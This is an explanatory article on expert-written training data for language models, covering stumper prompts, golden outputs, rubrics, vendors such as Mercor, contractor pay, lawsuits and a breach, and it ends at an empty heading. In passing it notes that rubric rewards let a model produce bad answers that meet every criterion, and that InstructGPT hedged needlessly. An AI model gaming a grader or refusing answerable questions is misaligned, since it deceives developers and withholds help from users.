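# Expert-written training data for language models: ideal answers, grading rubrics and prompts that expose failures

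## What expert-written training data is and where it enters training

Expert-written training data is text that lawyers, bankers, physicians, consultants and other professionals write for pay, and that AI companies use to train and test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it consists of prompts, golden outputs and rubrics. A prompt is a request that a user might type. Workers call a prompt a stumper if they wrote it to make a particular model fail. A golden output is the ideal answer to a prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for grading any answer to the prompt, including answers very different from the golden output.

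The buyers are mostly companies that build large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They get much of this material from data vendors, which recruit the experts and sell what they write. The best-known vendors are Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake. Mercor, founded in 2023, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that came from model developers. These figures come from a financial document that The Information reported on and 茄子 (2026) summarized in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* for the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi. In November Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that new funding had valued the company at $20 billion, and said its network had more than five million experts. In March, Mercor had counted around 30,000 professionals at work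 in a given week, so the size of the network is probably a poor guide to how many people are writing at any one time.

### One task, from its author to the model

The fullest public account of this work is *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a feature by the journalist Josh Dzieza for The Verge and New York Magazine, based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Dzieza reports that a developer usually orders data after finding a weakness in its model. If the model is bad at chemistry, for example, the developer pays a vendor to find chemists. The vendor gives the project a codename and tells the chemists only that they are working for "the client".

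In one kind of project, a team of consultants or bankers invents a company and writes a hundred or more documents for it, such as emails, meeting notes, slide decks and financial forecasts. In one case the company was a mining firm considering whether to go into data centers. Another team then uses the documents to look for requests that the model handles badly. In a made-up example, a consultant on this team asks whether the mining firm should go ahead, and the model recommends the project based on an electricity price that a later email had corrected. The request is now a stumper, and the next steps are to write the golden output, which is the recommendation a competent adviser would have sent, and then the rubric. One criterion might require the answer to use the corrected price, and another might require it to state how much the firm would have to invest. A grader marks each criterion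 as met or not met.

These tasks are sometimes split among several people or done in a different order. Dzieza met people who wrote rubrics, people who graded other people's rubrics, and people who wrote the golden output to fit a finished rubric. Some also had to write a reasoning trace, an account of every step that led them to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.

On one project that Dzieza describes, each task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the results. Once enough tasks are finished for a batch, the vendor delivers it, and the project stops while the developer finds out how the data affects the model. The developer may then order more, ask for something slightly different (only organic chemists, for example), or cancel. Much of the insecurity in workers' hours and pay comes from these pauses and changes in demand.

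Outsiders can see much less of what happens after delivery. European rules require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text and confirms that the company obtained private datasets from third parties. It describes those datasets only as covering diverse domains and content types, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the material professionals wrote or at what point in training Anthropic used it.

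### What each stage of training does with the material

Training begins with general pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting each next token (a word or part of one). Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text in all. A few thousand professionals can write only a tiny fraction of that amount, so the influence of their writing has to come from where in training the developer puts it.

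A model that has only been pretrained continues text fluently but does not reliably do what people ask. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, about a child, a young man and another child, which is a reasonable guess at what might follow such a sentence on a web page.

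Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines post-training as all training after the large-scale stage on primarily web data. Expert-written material is used mostly in post-training. Anthropic describes the post-training of a recent model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as "substantial", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from post-training techniques. The report uses the term slightly more broadly than Lambert does, because it includes letting a model use more computing power while it answers, which involves no training.

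The simplest form of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The developer supplies a prompt and its golden output. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one the expert wrote. Reasoning traces can be placed before the answer and trained on in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use rubrics directly. It also doesn't use the model's own attempts, which is a limitation because the model gets no signal about what was wrong with the answer it would have given.

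Learning from human preferences fills that gap. People look at several answers from the model and choose the better one, or rank them all. Nobody could do this for every answer a model produces in training, so the developer trains a separate reward model to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted choice:

P(a person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

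When two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being picked by a person. If answer A is one point ahead, its predicted chance is about 73%, and at two points it is about 88%. In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the main model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This score is called the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as replacing "hand-written reward functions with learned preference models". The developer needs prompts and a great many human choices for this method, but no golden outputs or rubrics.

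Some tasks can be graded much more simply. If the prompt asks for a program, a computer can run the program against a set of tests. If it asks for a number, the computer can compare the answer with the right one. A reward from a mechanical check like this is called a verifiable reward, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) expresses it as a function that equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such checks take little compute and always give the same result, so the model can make a huge number of attempts. However, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, notes that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind the answer.

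Rubrics are used where no mechanical check exists. A language model acting as a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* treats the mechanical check as the special case of a rubric with a single criterion. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, think the main advantage of rubrics over reward models is that their scores are easier to explain. A rubric leaves a record of which criteria the answer met, while a reward model produces only a number.

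### InstructGPT and its forty contractors

The modern practice of paying people to write for language models took shape in the paper by Ouyang and colleagues that the frog story came from. It describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 further with human help to produce models called InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and through Scale AI, after screening them on how well they recognized sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own, and how well they answered delicate prompts.

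The contractors wrote example answers, which the paper calls demonstrations, and they ranked answers from the models. The training data had three parts:

| Stage | Training prompts | Who wrote the prompts | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 by contractors, 1,430 by customers | Demonstrations |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 by contractors, 26,584 by customers | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
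| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All by customers | Nothing |

The number of supervised fine-tuning examples overstates how much people wrote, because the researchers built several examples from a single instruction by sampling different sets of its worked examples. Each ranking also supplied multiple comparisons, because the reward model trained on every pair of ranked answers, and nine answers make 36 pairs.

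Trained on this modest amount of data, the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, produced answers that labelers preferred to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Supervised fine-tuning alone beat GPT-3, and adding reinforcement learning improved the results further. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

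Many of the contractors had produced the training data, so their preference for InstructGPT might simply have reflected their own taste. But a separate group who had produced none of the data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Both groups came through the same vendors, so this is weak evidence about the preferences of other kinds of people.

### Why the work moved to professionals

These contractors were not specialists and did not need to be. Half of the demonstrations they wrote for customers' prompts were 39 tokens or shorter, about a couple of sentences. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, most had a bachelor's or a master's degree and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told them to skip evaluations for which they lacked the expertise. That was sensible in 2022, when nearly half of the prompts called for open-ended writing, but as a result, questions that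 only a specialist could judge tended to drop out of the data. Vendors now hire specialists to write such questions.

Another weakness of preference data is that people comparing two answers can easily tell whether an answer sounds careful, but may need an hour and a professional qualification to tell whether it is right. This weakness was already visible in InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model responded that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference.

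According to Dzieza, worries about a plateau spread through the AI industry around the beginning of 2025. Training on human grades had produced chatbots that were very good at sounding smart but still too unreliable to be of much use. Software was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs and prints what it should, and models could use that signal to become competent by trial and error. The same kind of check works for mathematics problems with a definite final answer, but not for legal memos or financial analyses, where there is no program to run and often no single correct text to compare with. So AI companies paid professionals to write tests for this kind of work, and Dzieza estimates that together they spent billions of dollars on it.

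A rubric, or list of criteria, stands in for a test by replacing one vague question, such as whether a memo is good, with a dozen narrow ones that a judge model has some chance of answering correctly. An expert still has to decide which points a good memo must contain and how much each is worth, and any error in those decisions affects every score that follows. The expert makes the decisions once, in writing, and the developer can then apply them to thousands of answers that the expert will never see.

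The story of the plateau deserves some caution, since it rests on what people in the industry told a reporter, and vendors profit from the belief that general annotators are no longer enough. The spending is easier to confirm, and it is spreading beyond the American laboratories. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to sell to Chinese developers. Mechanical checks remain useful alongside the work of professionals. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than either kind of reward alone.

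### Text to imitate, reward, exam

The same prompt, golden output and rubric can serve three different purposes, which are easy to confuse because the files look identical.

| | As text to imitate | As a reward | As an exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Comes before the example answer | The model answers it many times during training | The model answers it after training |
| Golden output | The words the model learns to reproduce | Optional, as a reference answer for the judge model | Optional, as a reference answer for the grader |
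| Rubric | No direct use | Turns each attempt into a score that changes the model | Turns each answer into a score that people read |

When a model is trained to imitate expert-written material, the ideal answer matters most, and the model learns to repeat any mistake in it. When the material is used to reward the model, the rubric matters most. The model may never see the ideal answer and can arrive at a good one the expert had not thought of, but it can also arrive at a bad one that satisfies every criterion. When the material is used as a test, it doesn't change the model, and the score goes to the developer or to a customer deciding what to buy.

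A test is informative only if its questions were kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer had prompts in both the training data and the test. Vendors now sell both training data and tests. Mercor offers post-training data and evaluations, and Foody writes that the AI laboratories and its other corporate customers "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". This is attractive because anyone who can write a good rubric for training can also write one for a test. But it also means that the same people, with the same idea of a good answer, may be writing both the training data and the test, and keeping the test questions out of training doesn't prevent that.

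## Recruiting, paying and checking the professionals

Many people who write training data find the work through an ordinary job advertisement. Katya (a pseudonym), a former journalist whom Dzieza interviewed, clicked on a LinkedIn post advertising copywriting jobs starting at $45 an hour. It took her to Mercor's website, but she closed the tab when she saw that the next step was an on-camera interview with an AI program named Melvin. A few weeks later Mercor invited her to apply, and because she was still out of work, she did the interview. Melvin asked specific questions about her résumé, and some weeks after that Mercor offered her a job.

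Vendors that interview this way have no reason to limit how many people they see. Katya has applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which is not unusual. Some vendors add automated skills tests, and Mercor offers referral rewards. Its *Legal Domain Expert* listing offers up to $1,600, for a much more selective job than Katya's. Applicants need a law degree, at least five years of practice, a current license and a real specialty. The lawyer who gets the job will check other people's tasks for "answers that read well but would not survive professional scrutiny", and will turn "tacit legal judgment into explicit, teachable criteria". An interview can show that someone knows the law, but it is weaker evidence that they can write such criteria, which practicing lawyers seldom have to do.

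Katya's offer came with a contract, a background check and software to monitor her computer. Workers have little room to negotiate. According to The Lowdown Blog's *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a worker named Kittel thought the intellectual property clause went too far and tried to change it. Melvin replied by email that the contract could not be changed. Mercor says the clause covers a worker's own writing or code only if the worker chooses to use it in a project.

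If workers find out which developer is buying their work, the contracts also forbid them to tell anyone, including colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe the job only in general terms, such as improving models for "a top AI lab". Workers are so afraid of breaking these rules that in public forums they replace project codenames with their own, for example calling a project named Raven "Poe".

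Work can begin within an hour of an offer. Katya's second offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced on Slack that new tasks would arrive in half an hour. People dropped what they were doing and rushed to complete as many as they could while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. Under this system, each task goes to whoever is fastest, who may not be the person who knows the most about it.

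Other workers then review the results. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, in an essay that Longreads excerpted, remembers waiting in line on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Guidance is often poor. Lawyers, designers and writers complained to Dzieza about contradictory instructions from managers just out of college. Chris, a television producer, said that a carefully worded question might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." Poor guidance is a problem for the data as well as the workers, because two lawyers who each use their own judgment will write rubrics to different standards.

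People can lose the work as suddenly as they got it. On Surge AI's platform, Data Annotation Tech, they often find out only when they log in and see no tasks. One man found that the support button no longer worked. He never learned whether the quality of his work had slipped, and workers who get no explanation can't correct their mistakes.

### Why projects stop without warning

Projects pause while the developer tests each batch, and the next order may come with new instructions that make each task take longer than the vendor assumed when it quoted a price. In an invented example, a vendor charges $500 for a task that takes a lawyer four hours at $80 an hour, and keeps $180. If the new instructions add two hours, the lawyer costs $480 and the vendor keeps $20. The vendor can accept the smaller margin, cut the lawyer's pay or demand the same task in less time. Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke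 with said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. On her third project, Katya had to write rubrics as before and also find prompts the model failed on, in the same amount of time and for $8 an hour less.

Vendors have little bargaining power of their own. Only about half a dozen AI companies buy this data in bulk, in contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. A senior employee of one large vendor told Dzieza that developers sometimes don't know exactly what data they need, or are shopping around for a better deal, and tell vendors little. A purchase can fall through after the vendor has trained a thousand people for it. Vendors protect themselves by keeping more workers on call than they need. This costs them almost nothing, because the workers are independent contractors, who get no paid leave, health insurance or unemployment benefits.

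Fowler worked on seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. *I Work in Hollywood* describes one that was supposed to provide 20 hours a week for two months. She got 10 hours a week for two weeks, with constant stops and starts, before it ended one morning without notice. Mercor told her that it tries to give "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job when they had signed up for project work. That fairly describes the contracts, but workers on one project that closed in early November had heard that it would run through the end of the year.

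Some projects end because the model has become too capable. One linguist wrote three or four rubrics a week for a year. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he struggled to finish even one rubric a week. The project closed, and he went five months without work.

### What the work pays

Most headlines about pay give the highest advertised rate, as in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on advertisements for civil rights attorneys, physicists and software engineers. Mercor's *Explore open AI roles for lawyers* shows the ordinary range for lawyers more clearly, because it lists what recent projects have paid. There is less public data for other professions,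 and some of it comes from the website AI Productivity, which gives a single rate for each profession.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to 400 | Advertised ceiling | PYMNTS |
| Lawyer in corporate, regulatory or patent and trademark work | 100–150 | Range for recent projects | Mercor |
| Lawyer on a generalist project | 55–135 | Range for recent projects | Mercor |
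| Senior lawyer, employed full time | 60–100 | Range for one position | Mercor |
| Dermatologist | Up to 250 | Reported ceiling | AI Productivity |
| Condensed matter physicist | 170 | Advertised rate | PYMNTS |
| Poet | 150 | Reported rate | AI Productivity |
| Software engineer | Up to 120 | Advertised ceiling | PYMNTS |
| Writer of social media captions | 45 | Reported rate | AI Productivity |
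| Person labeling Instagram videos | 21, later 16 | Rate paid to thousands of people | Dzieza |

A lawyer who signs up after seeing the $400 hourly rate will probably earn between a quarter and a third of it. Hours matter at least as much as the rate. AI Productivity reports that Mercor pays more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 active contractors, or about $50 a day each. Other reports put the total at over $4 million a day, which is about $133 each if divided among 30,000 people. A corporate lawyer at the bottom of Mercor's range would earn that in 80 minutes, so most contractors must be working short hours, or at rates far below the headline ones, or both. Pay also varies enormously between contractors. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a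 week, and Dzieza met a playwright making $10,000 a month.

These totals don't give a reliable estimate of Mercor's profit. Its revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 averages about $3.4 million a day, less than the $4 million a day it reportedly pays out. The $4 million figure may count only working days or come from a busier part of the year.

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and invited them to do the same work on a new project at $16, the rate shown in the table. According to AI Productivity, the company justified the cut partly by promising "steadier task volumes". The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not recruit in those states, but that people there who were already on the project could stay if they wanted to. The new project had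 no team leads to ask for help, and Mercor had deleted the support channels.

People who have managed data companies told Dzieza that a new vendor commonly attracts workers from its rivals with better pay and treatment, and that conditions then get worse as it competes for the next large contract. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worries that whole professions could end up underbidding each other in this way, and suggests union-like organizations that would own data collectively. For now, demand is growing. PYMNTS reports that data annotator is fourth on LinkedIn's list of the fastest-growing American jobs, and that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work.

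### Time limits, monitoring and the use of chatbots

Vendors pay either by the task or by the hour, and both methods can damage the data. Bisma Farooq, one of the reporters in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, labeled data for the vendor Invisible Technologies. She earned more when she finished more tasks, and found the competition for them exhausting. Khaleda Khan, another of the reporters, had a six-month contract with the AI company xAI and spent much of her time tracing how its chatbot Grok had reached an answer and correcting fabricated facts. People paid by the task probably wouldn't do such slow checking for long. The two jobs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

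Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush, but the vendor can't be sure that people are working, so many vendors monitor them. Chris's computer ran a program called Insightful, which recorded everything he did. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive, and if Chris stopped typing for a few minutes, the program showed a message asking whether he had been working. This is an awkward way to supervise a professional, since much of the job is reading and thinking. Chris began switching the program off while he read instructions, so that he would appear to work faster.

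Most projects also have a target time, and a worker who goes over it risks removal. Chris responded by stopping the clock at the target and finishing the task unpaid. At a nominal $80 an hour, someone who needs eight hours for a task but records only three and a half earns $280, or $35 an hour. The vendor's records will then show the task taking three and a half hours, which makes the limit look reasonable.

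In one of Dzieza's cases, a retail expert was writing requests for inventory dashboards that a model would get wrong. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She turned off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her prompt so that they couldn't answer it. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded AI-generated and, if so, to make it sound more human.

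All the data companies forbid this. The developer is paying for a retail expert's knowledge of what goes wrong in a stockroom, and in this case it got a chatbot's prediction of what chatbots get wrong. Researchers have also found that models get worse when trained repeatedly on other models' output, an effect they call model collapse. Developers sometimes train on AI-written text on purpose, but then they know what it is and can check it. They are much less likely to check text they believe a specialist wrote.

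Vendors say that preventing AI use is one of their main reasons for the monitoring, and their employees describe keeping AI text out as a constant battle. In a 2023 study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts. To detect AI use, they trained a classifier to tell human summaries from AI-written ones and recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study with other colleagues, the figure was around 30%, and it fell by about half when the researchers asked people not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

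Those workers did small tasks for small payments, and a licensed lawyer with a well-paid contract has more to lose. However, chatbots have become far more useful for professional writing since 2023. The estimates show that the problem can be large, but they are a poor basis for guessing how many golden outputs a chatbot wrote. The retail expert would probably have escaped both 2023 checks, because she had the text reworded and she switched off the software that could have recorded her. Giving her eight hours again might have worked better than any detector.

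### Contractors, employees and the courts

Almost everyone described so far was an independent contractor, but Mercor also advertises a full-time legal position. The lawyer is employed by a staffing company, Cincinnatus, for an initial six months at 40 hours a week, and spends part of each week at the AI developer's offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. The job pays $60 to $100 an hour, which is less than many contractors get, but full-time hours can make the weekly total higher. An employee on $60 an hour earns $2,400 for a 40-hour week, while a contractor on $150 an hour who gets ten hours of work earns $1,500. The employee can also ask the researchers what the data is for, which a contractor working for an unnamed client cannot do.

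Whether the contractors should legally have been employees is now a question for the courts. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can prove three things, known as the ABC test:

- A: the worker is free from the company's control in doing the work;
- B: the work is outside the company's usual business;
- C: the worker has an independently established business of the same kind.

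Condition B looks very hard to meet for a company that sells training data. Vendors' quality controls, such as detailed instructions, time limits and monitoring, make condition A harder to meet because they are also evidence that the vendor controls the worker. A lawyer with a private practice who takes on projects in slow months might satisfy condition C, but the company has to prove all three conditions.

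The case against Scale AI has gone furthest. Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued in December 2024, alleging that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when tasks ran over its estimates and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale denied liability but agreed to pay $12.5 million. According to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a San Francisco court has given preliminary approval to the settlement, which covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, which represents employees in such cases, sees the settlement as a sign of how hard the ABC test is to meet. That may be right, but a settlement creates no precedent, and $12.5 million is a small sum for a company valued at more than $29 billion. The US Department of Labor dropped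 its own investigation of Scale in May 2025, according to Gazetteer SF's *Department of Labor dropped investigation into firm*.

Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* describes the firm's suits against Scale and Surge AI, which include claims for unpaid training time. The Surge plaintiffs allege that the company deliberately misclassified them and gained a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Misclassification suits by AI trainers were still pending in California in July 2026, according to Kaufman Dolowich's *The Recorder, ‘Hidden Workforce’* (2026).

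Workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026. Another followed in a federal court in Texas in May. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports the claim that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. In June, in the latest reported step in the case, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If Mercor succeeds, a private arbitrator will probably hear only one worker's claim, leaving undecided whether the others were misclassified.

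Even a clear victory for the workers might not improve conditions for long. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, contrasts them with Uber drivers, who have to be in a city to work there and so can organize and press for local rules. If data workers in California did the same, vendors could recruit elsewhere.

### Trade secrets and the Mercor breach

The secrecy around this work protects the developers most. The rubrics and the prompts that expose failures would show a competitor where a model is weak, what its developer is trying to fix and what the developer counts as a good answer. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, argues that the secrecy also keeps pay down, because workers can't use their experience to bargain if they aren't allowed to say what they have done.

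Other companies' secrets are at risk too. *The irony of AI teaching machines your old job* (2026) quotes Mercor's chief executive as saying that banks such as Goldman Sachs don't want to give AI developers the data to automate their business, so the developers need contractors who used to work at such companies and understand how they operate. A former banker may use general skills but usually has no right to use an old employer's documents. This is probably one reason vendors have teams invent whole companies and write the paperwork from scratch. Plaintiffs in a California class action allege that Mercor trained clients' models on material that may belong to other companies, and that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes what it calls "speculative claims", in a statement quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup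 Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*.

That suit followed a security breach. In late March 2026, the makers of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, disclosed that an intruder had inserted malware into some versions, and Mercor was one of the companies using it. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), and other developers began to reconsider theirs.

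The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic and a class action affecting more than 40,000 people. It also said the attackers may have obtained the developers' training methods. The exposure of personal information is better established, because Mercor acknowledged it in its *Notice of Data Breach* (June 2026) and offered the affected experts free credit monitoring.

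Competing developers had been sending their plans to the same vendor, so one piece of compromised software put several of them at risk. The breach does not seem to have deterred investors. In November, Foody announced that Mercor had raised $750 million from investors including Nvidia and Salesforce, at twice its valuation at the time of the breach.

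## Writing prompts that make the model fail

Prompts that stump models are hard to write, partly because models fail where few people would think to look. Dzieza writes that models able to solve advanced physics problems may still tell a traveler to change between train lines that don't connect. A worker who was trying to stump models with requests for inventory dashboards told Dzieza that the task "sounds easy, but it's really hard."

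### From a first draft to a repeatable failure

To make the model fail, an author might write a question from a client, a software vendor whose contract caps its liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. Amendment 2 doubles the cap for data breaches. The fees are $40,000 a month, a breach occurs in month 15, and written notice is due within five business days. The client asks what its maximum exposure is and what it should do now.

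The main contract caps exposure at twelve months of fees, or $480,000, and Amendment 2 doubles the cap to $960,000. The client should also send the written notice within the five business days. The model finds the cap in the main contract but misses the amendment, so it reports a maximum exposure of $480,000.

The author should work out the answer before running the model, because a confident wrong answer can sway even a specialist who hasn't solved the problem yet. The author should then run the prompt several times, in a new conversation each time, because a model's output is partly random and the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

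One failure is weak evidence that a prompt is hard for the model, especially after a long search. Suppose a model gets a task right 90% of the time, and the author tries twenty small rewordings that don't change that rate. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and an author who stops at the first failure will think the last rewording caused it. The author can check this by running the final wording four more times, since a model that is right 90% of the time fails four times in a row only once in 10,000.

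Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a much looser rule in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of simple everyday questions released in November 2026. They kept a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four runs. A question that every model answered correctly 98% of the time would still have a 33% chance of passing that filter. The rule suits a test of reliability. The best five models could do nearly all of the tasks, but not every time. They gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter score that required consistent success over repeated attempts and closely related questions. A developer that wants to fix a particular weakness needs failures that repeat more often than these. Google DeepMind is also offering the public $50,000 in prizes for more tasks that trip up leading models,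 according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

The failure also has to come from the model and not from a mistake by the author. If the author forgot to attach Amendment 2, $480,000 is the right answer to the prompt the model received. If the contract contains another exception to the cap that the author overlooked, $960,000 may be wrong too. The best check is for another lawyer to solve the problem without seeing the author's answer, because someone who has seen it may simply agree with it.

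Next, the author records why the model failed. Well-chosen numbers make this easier, because different mistakes produce different answers. In the contract question, an answer of $480,000 suggests that the model missed the amendment. An answer of $600,000 would suggest that it missed the amendment and also added up all 15 months of fees, while $1.2 million would suggest that it applied the amendment to the wrong total. A model might also get the exposure right but leave out the notice. These mistakes call for different training data, so recording only that the model was wrong is of little use to a developer deciding what to order next.

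If the model keeps succeeding, the author revises the task and starts again. Good revisions add a difficulty that a real client might bring, such as more paperwork or an out-of-date summary of the contract. Vague wording also lowers the model's success rate, but a competent lawyer would fail too. When authors are given less time per task, the repeated runs and the second lawyer's solution are probably the easiest steps to skip.

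### Simulated workplaces

A contract with a couple of amendments fits into one prompt, and strong models seldom miss anything in so little text. Professionals usually work with far more, which is another reason for vendors to have teams invent whole companies. On the projects Dzieza describes, Mercor gave each team its own email accounts, calendars and chat apps, and told members to "role-play a real-life team within your profession." One worker remembered spending several 16-hour days producing documents. Workers also saw references to teams such as Management Consulting World No. 133, so there may be hundreds of them.

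In such a world, Amendment 2 could be one file among a hundred or more, with several old emails quoting the original cap. The model would then have to find the amendment without being told it exists, and work out that it overrides the emails. Having a separate team write the stumpers probably helps, because the people who wrote the documents know where everything is and would misjudge how hard a given fact is to find.

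It is also easy to introduce contradictions into these worlds by accident, because a hundred documents make 4,950 pairs, any of which might conflict. If an invoice in the contract example showed a different monthly fee from the contract, the question would have no single right answer. The second team might mistake the contradiction for a deliberate trap and build a stumper on it.

Using one world for many prompts saves the work of writing a new world for each, but those prompts are not independent of each other. A model trained on twenty of them could learn which of the company's files matter, and then do well on the twenty-first without having become better at searching. A fair test therefore needs worlds that were not used in training.

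### Hard but not impossible

A prompt that the model fails every time is fine for a test but can be useless for reinforcement learning. In a common form of this training, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the developer makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If every answer gets the same score, none is above average, so the group provides no training signal.

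With pass-or-fail scoring, eight attempts and a probability p of passing on each attempt, the chance of a group without any signal is

P(no signal) = p^8 + (1 − p)^8

The first term is the chance that all eight attempts pass and the second is the chance that all eight fail.

| Pass rate | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 66% |
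| 100% | 100% |

At a 5% pass rate, about two-thirds of the computing power used on the prompt is wasted. The developer could use larger groups of attempts, but this won't help if the model never passes the prompt.

A vendor's rule for accepting prompts can exclude many of the ones most useful for training. Suppose it accepts only prompts that the model fails four times out of four. A prompt with a 20% pass rate would be good training material, but it has only a 41% chance of being accepted. A prompt with a 50% pass rate would be even better, but its chance is only 6%. Impossible prompts are always accepted. For reinforcement learning, it would make more sense to run the model 20 or 30 times on each prompt and keep those it passes occasionally.

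Rubrics loosen this constraint because they give partial credit. All eight answers to the contract question might put the exposure at $480,000, but if three of them mention the written notice, those three score higher, and the difference in scores gives a training signal. However, that signal only teaches the model to mention the notice, and teaches it nothing about the amendment, which was the reason for writing the prompt.

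A prompt that the model can't solve yet can still be used for supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require the model to succeed by itself. It may also become useful for reinforcement learning later. As the model improves, its pass rate on the prompt may rise from 0% to 50% and then approach 100%, so the prompt is most useful for a limited time. This is one reason developers keep ordering new prompts that make the model fail.

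### Adversarial filtering before chatbots

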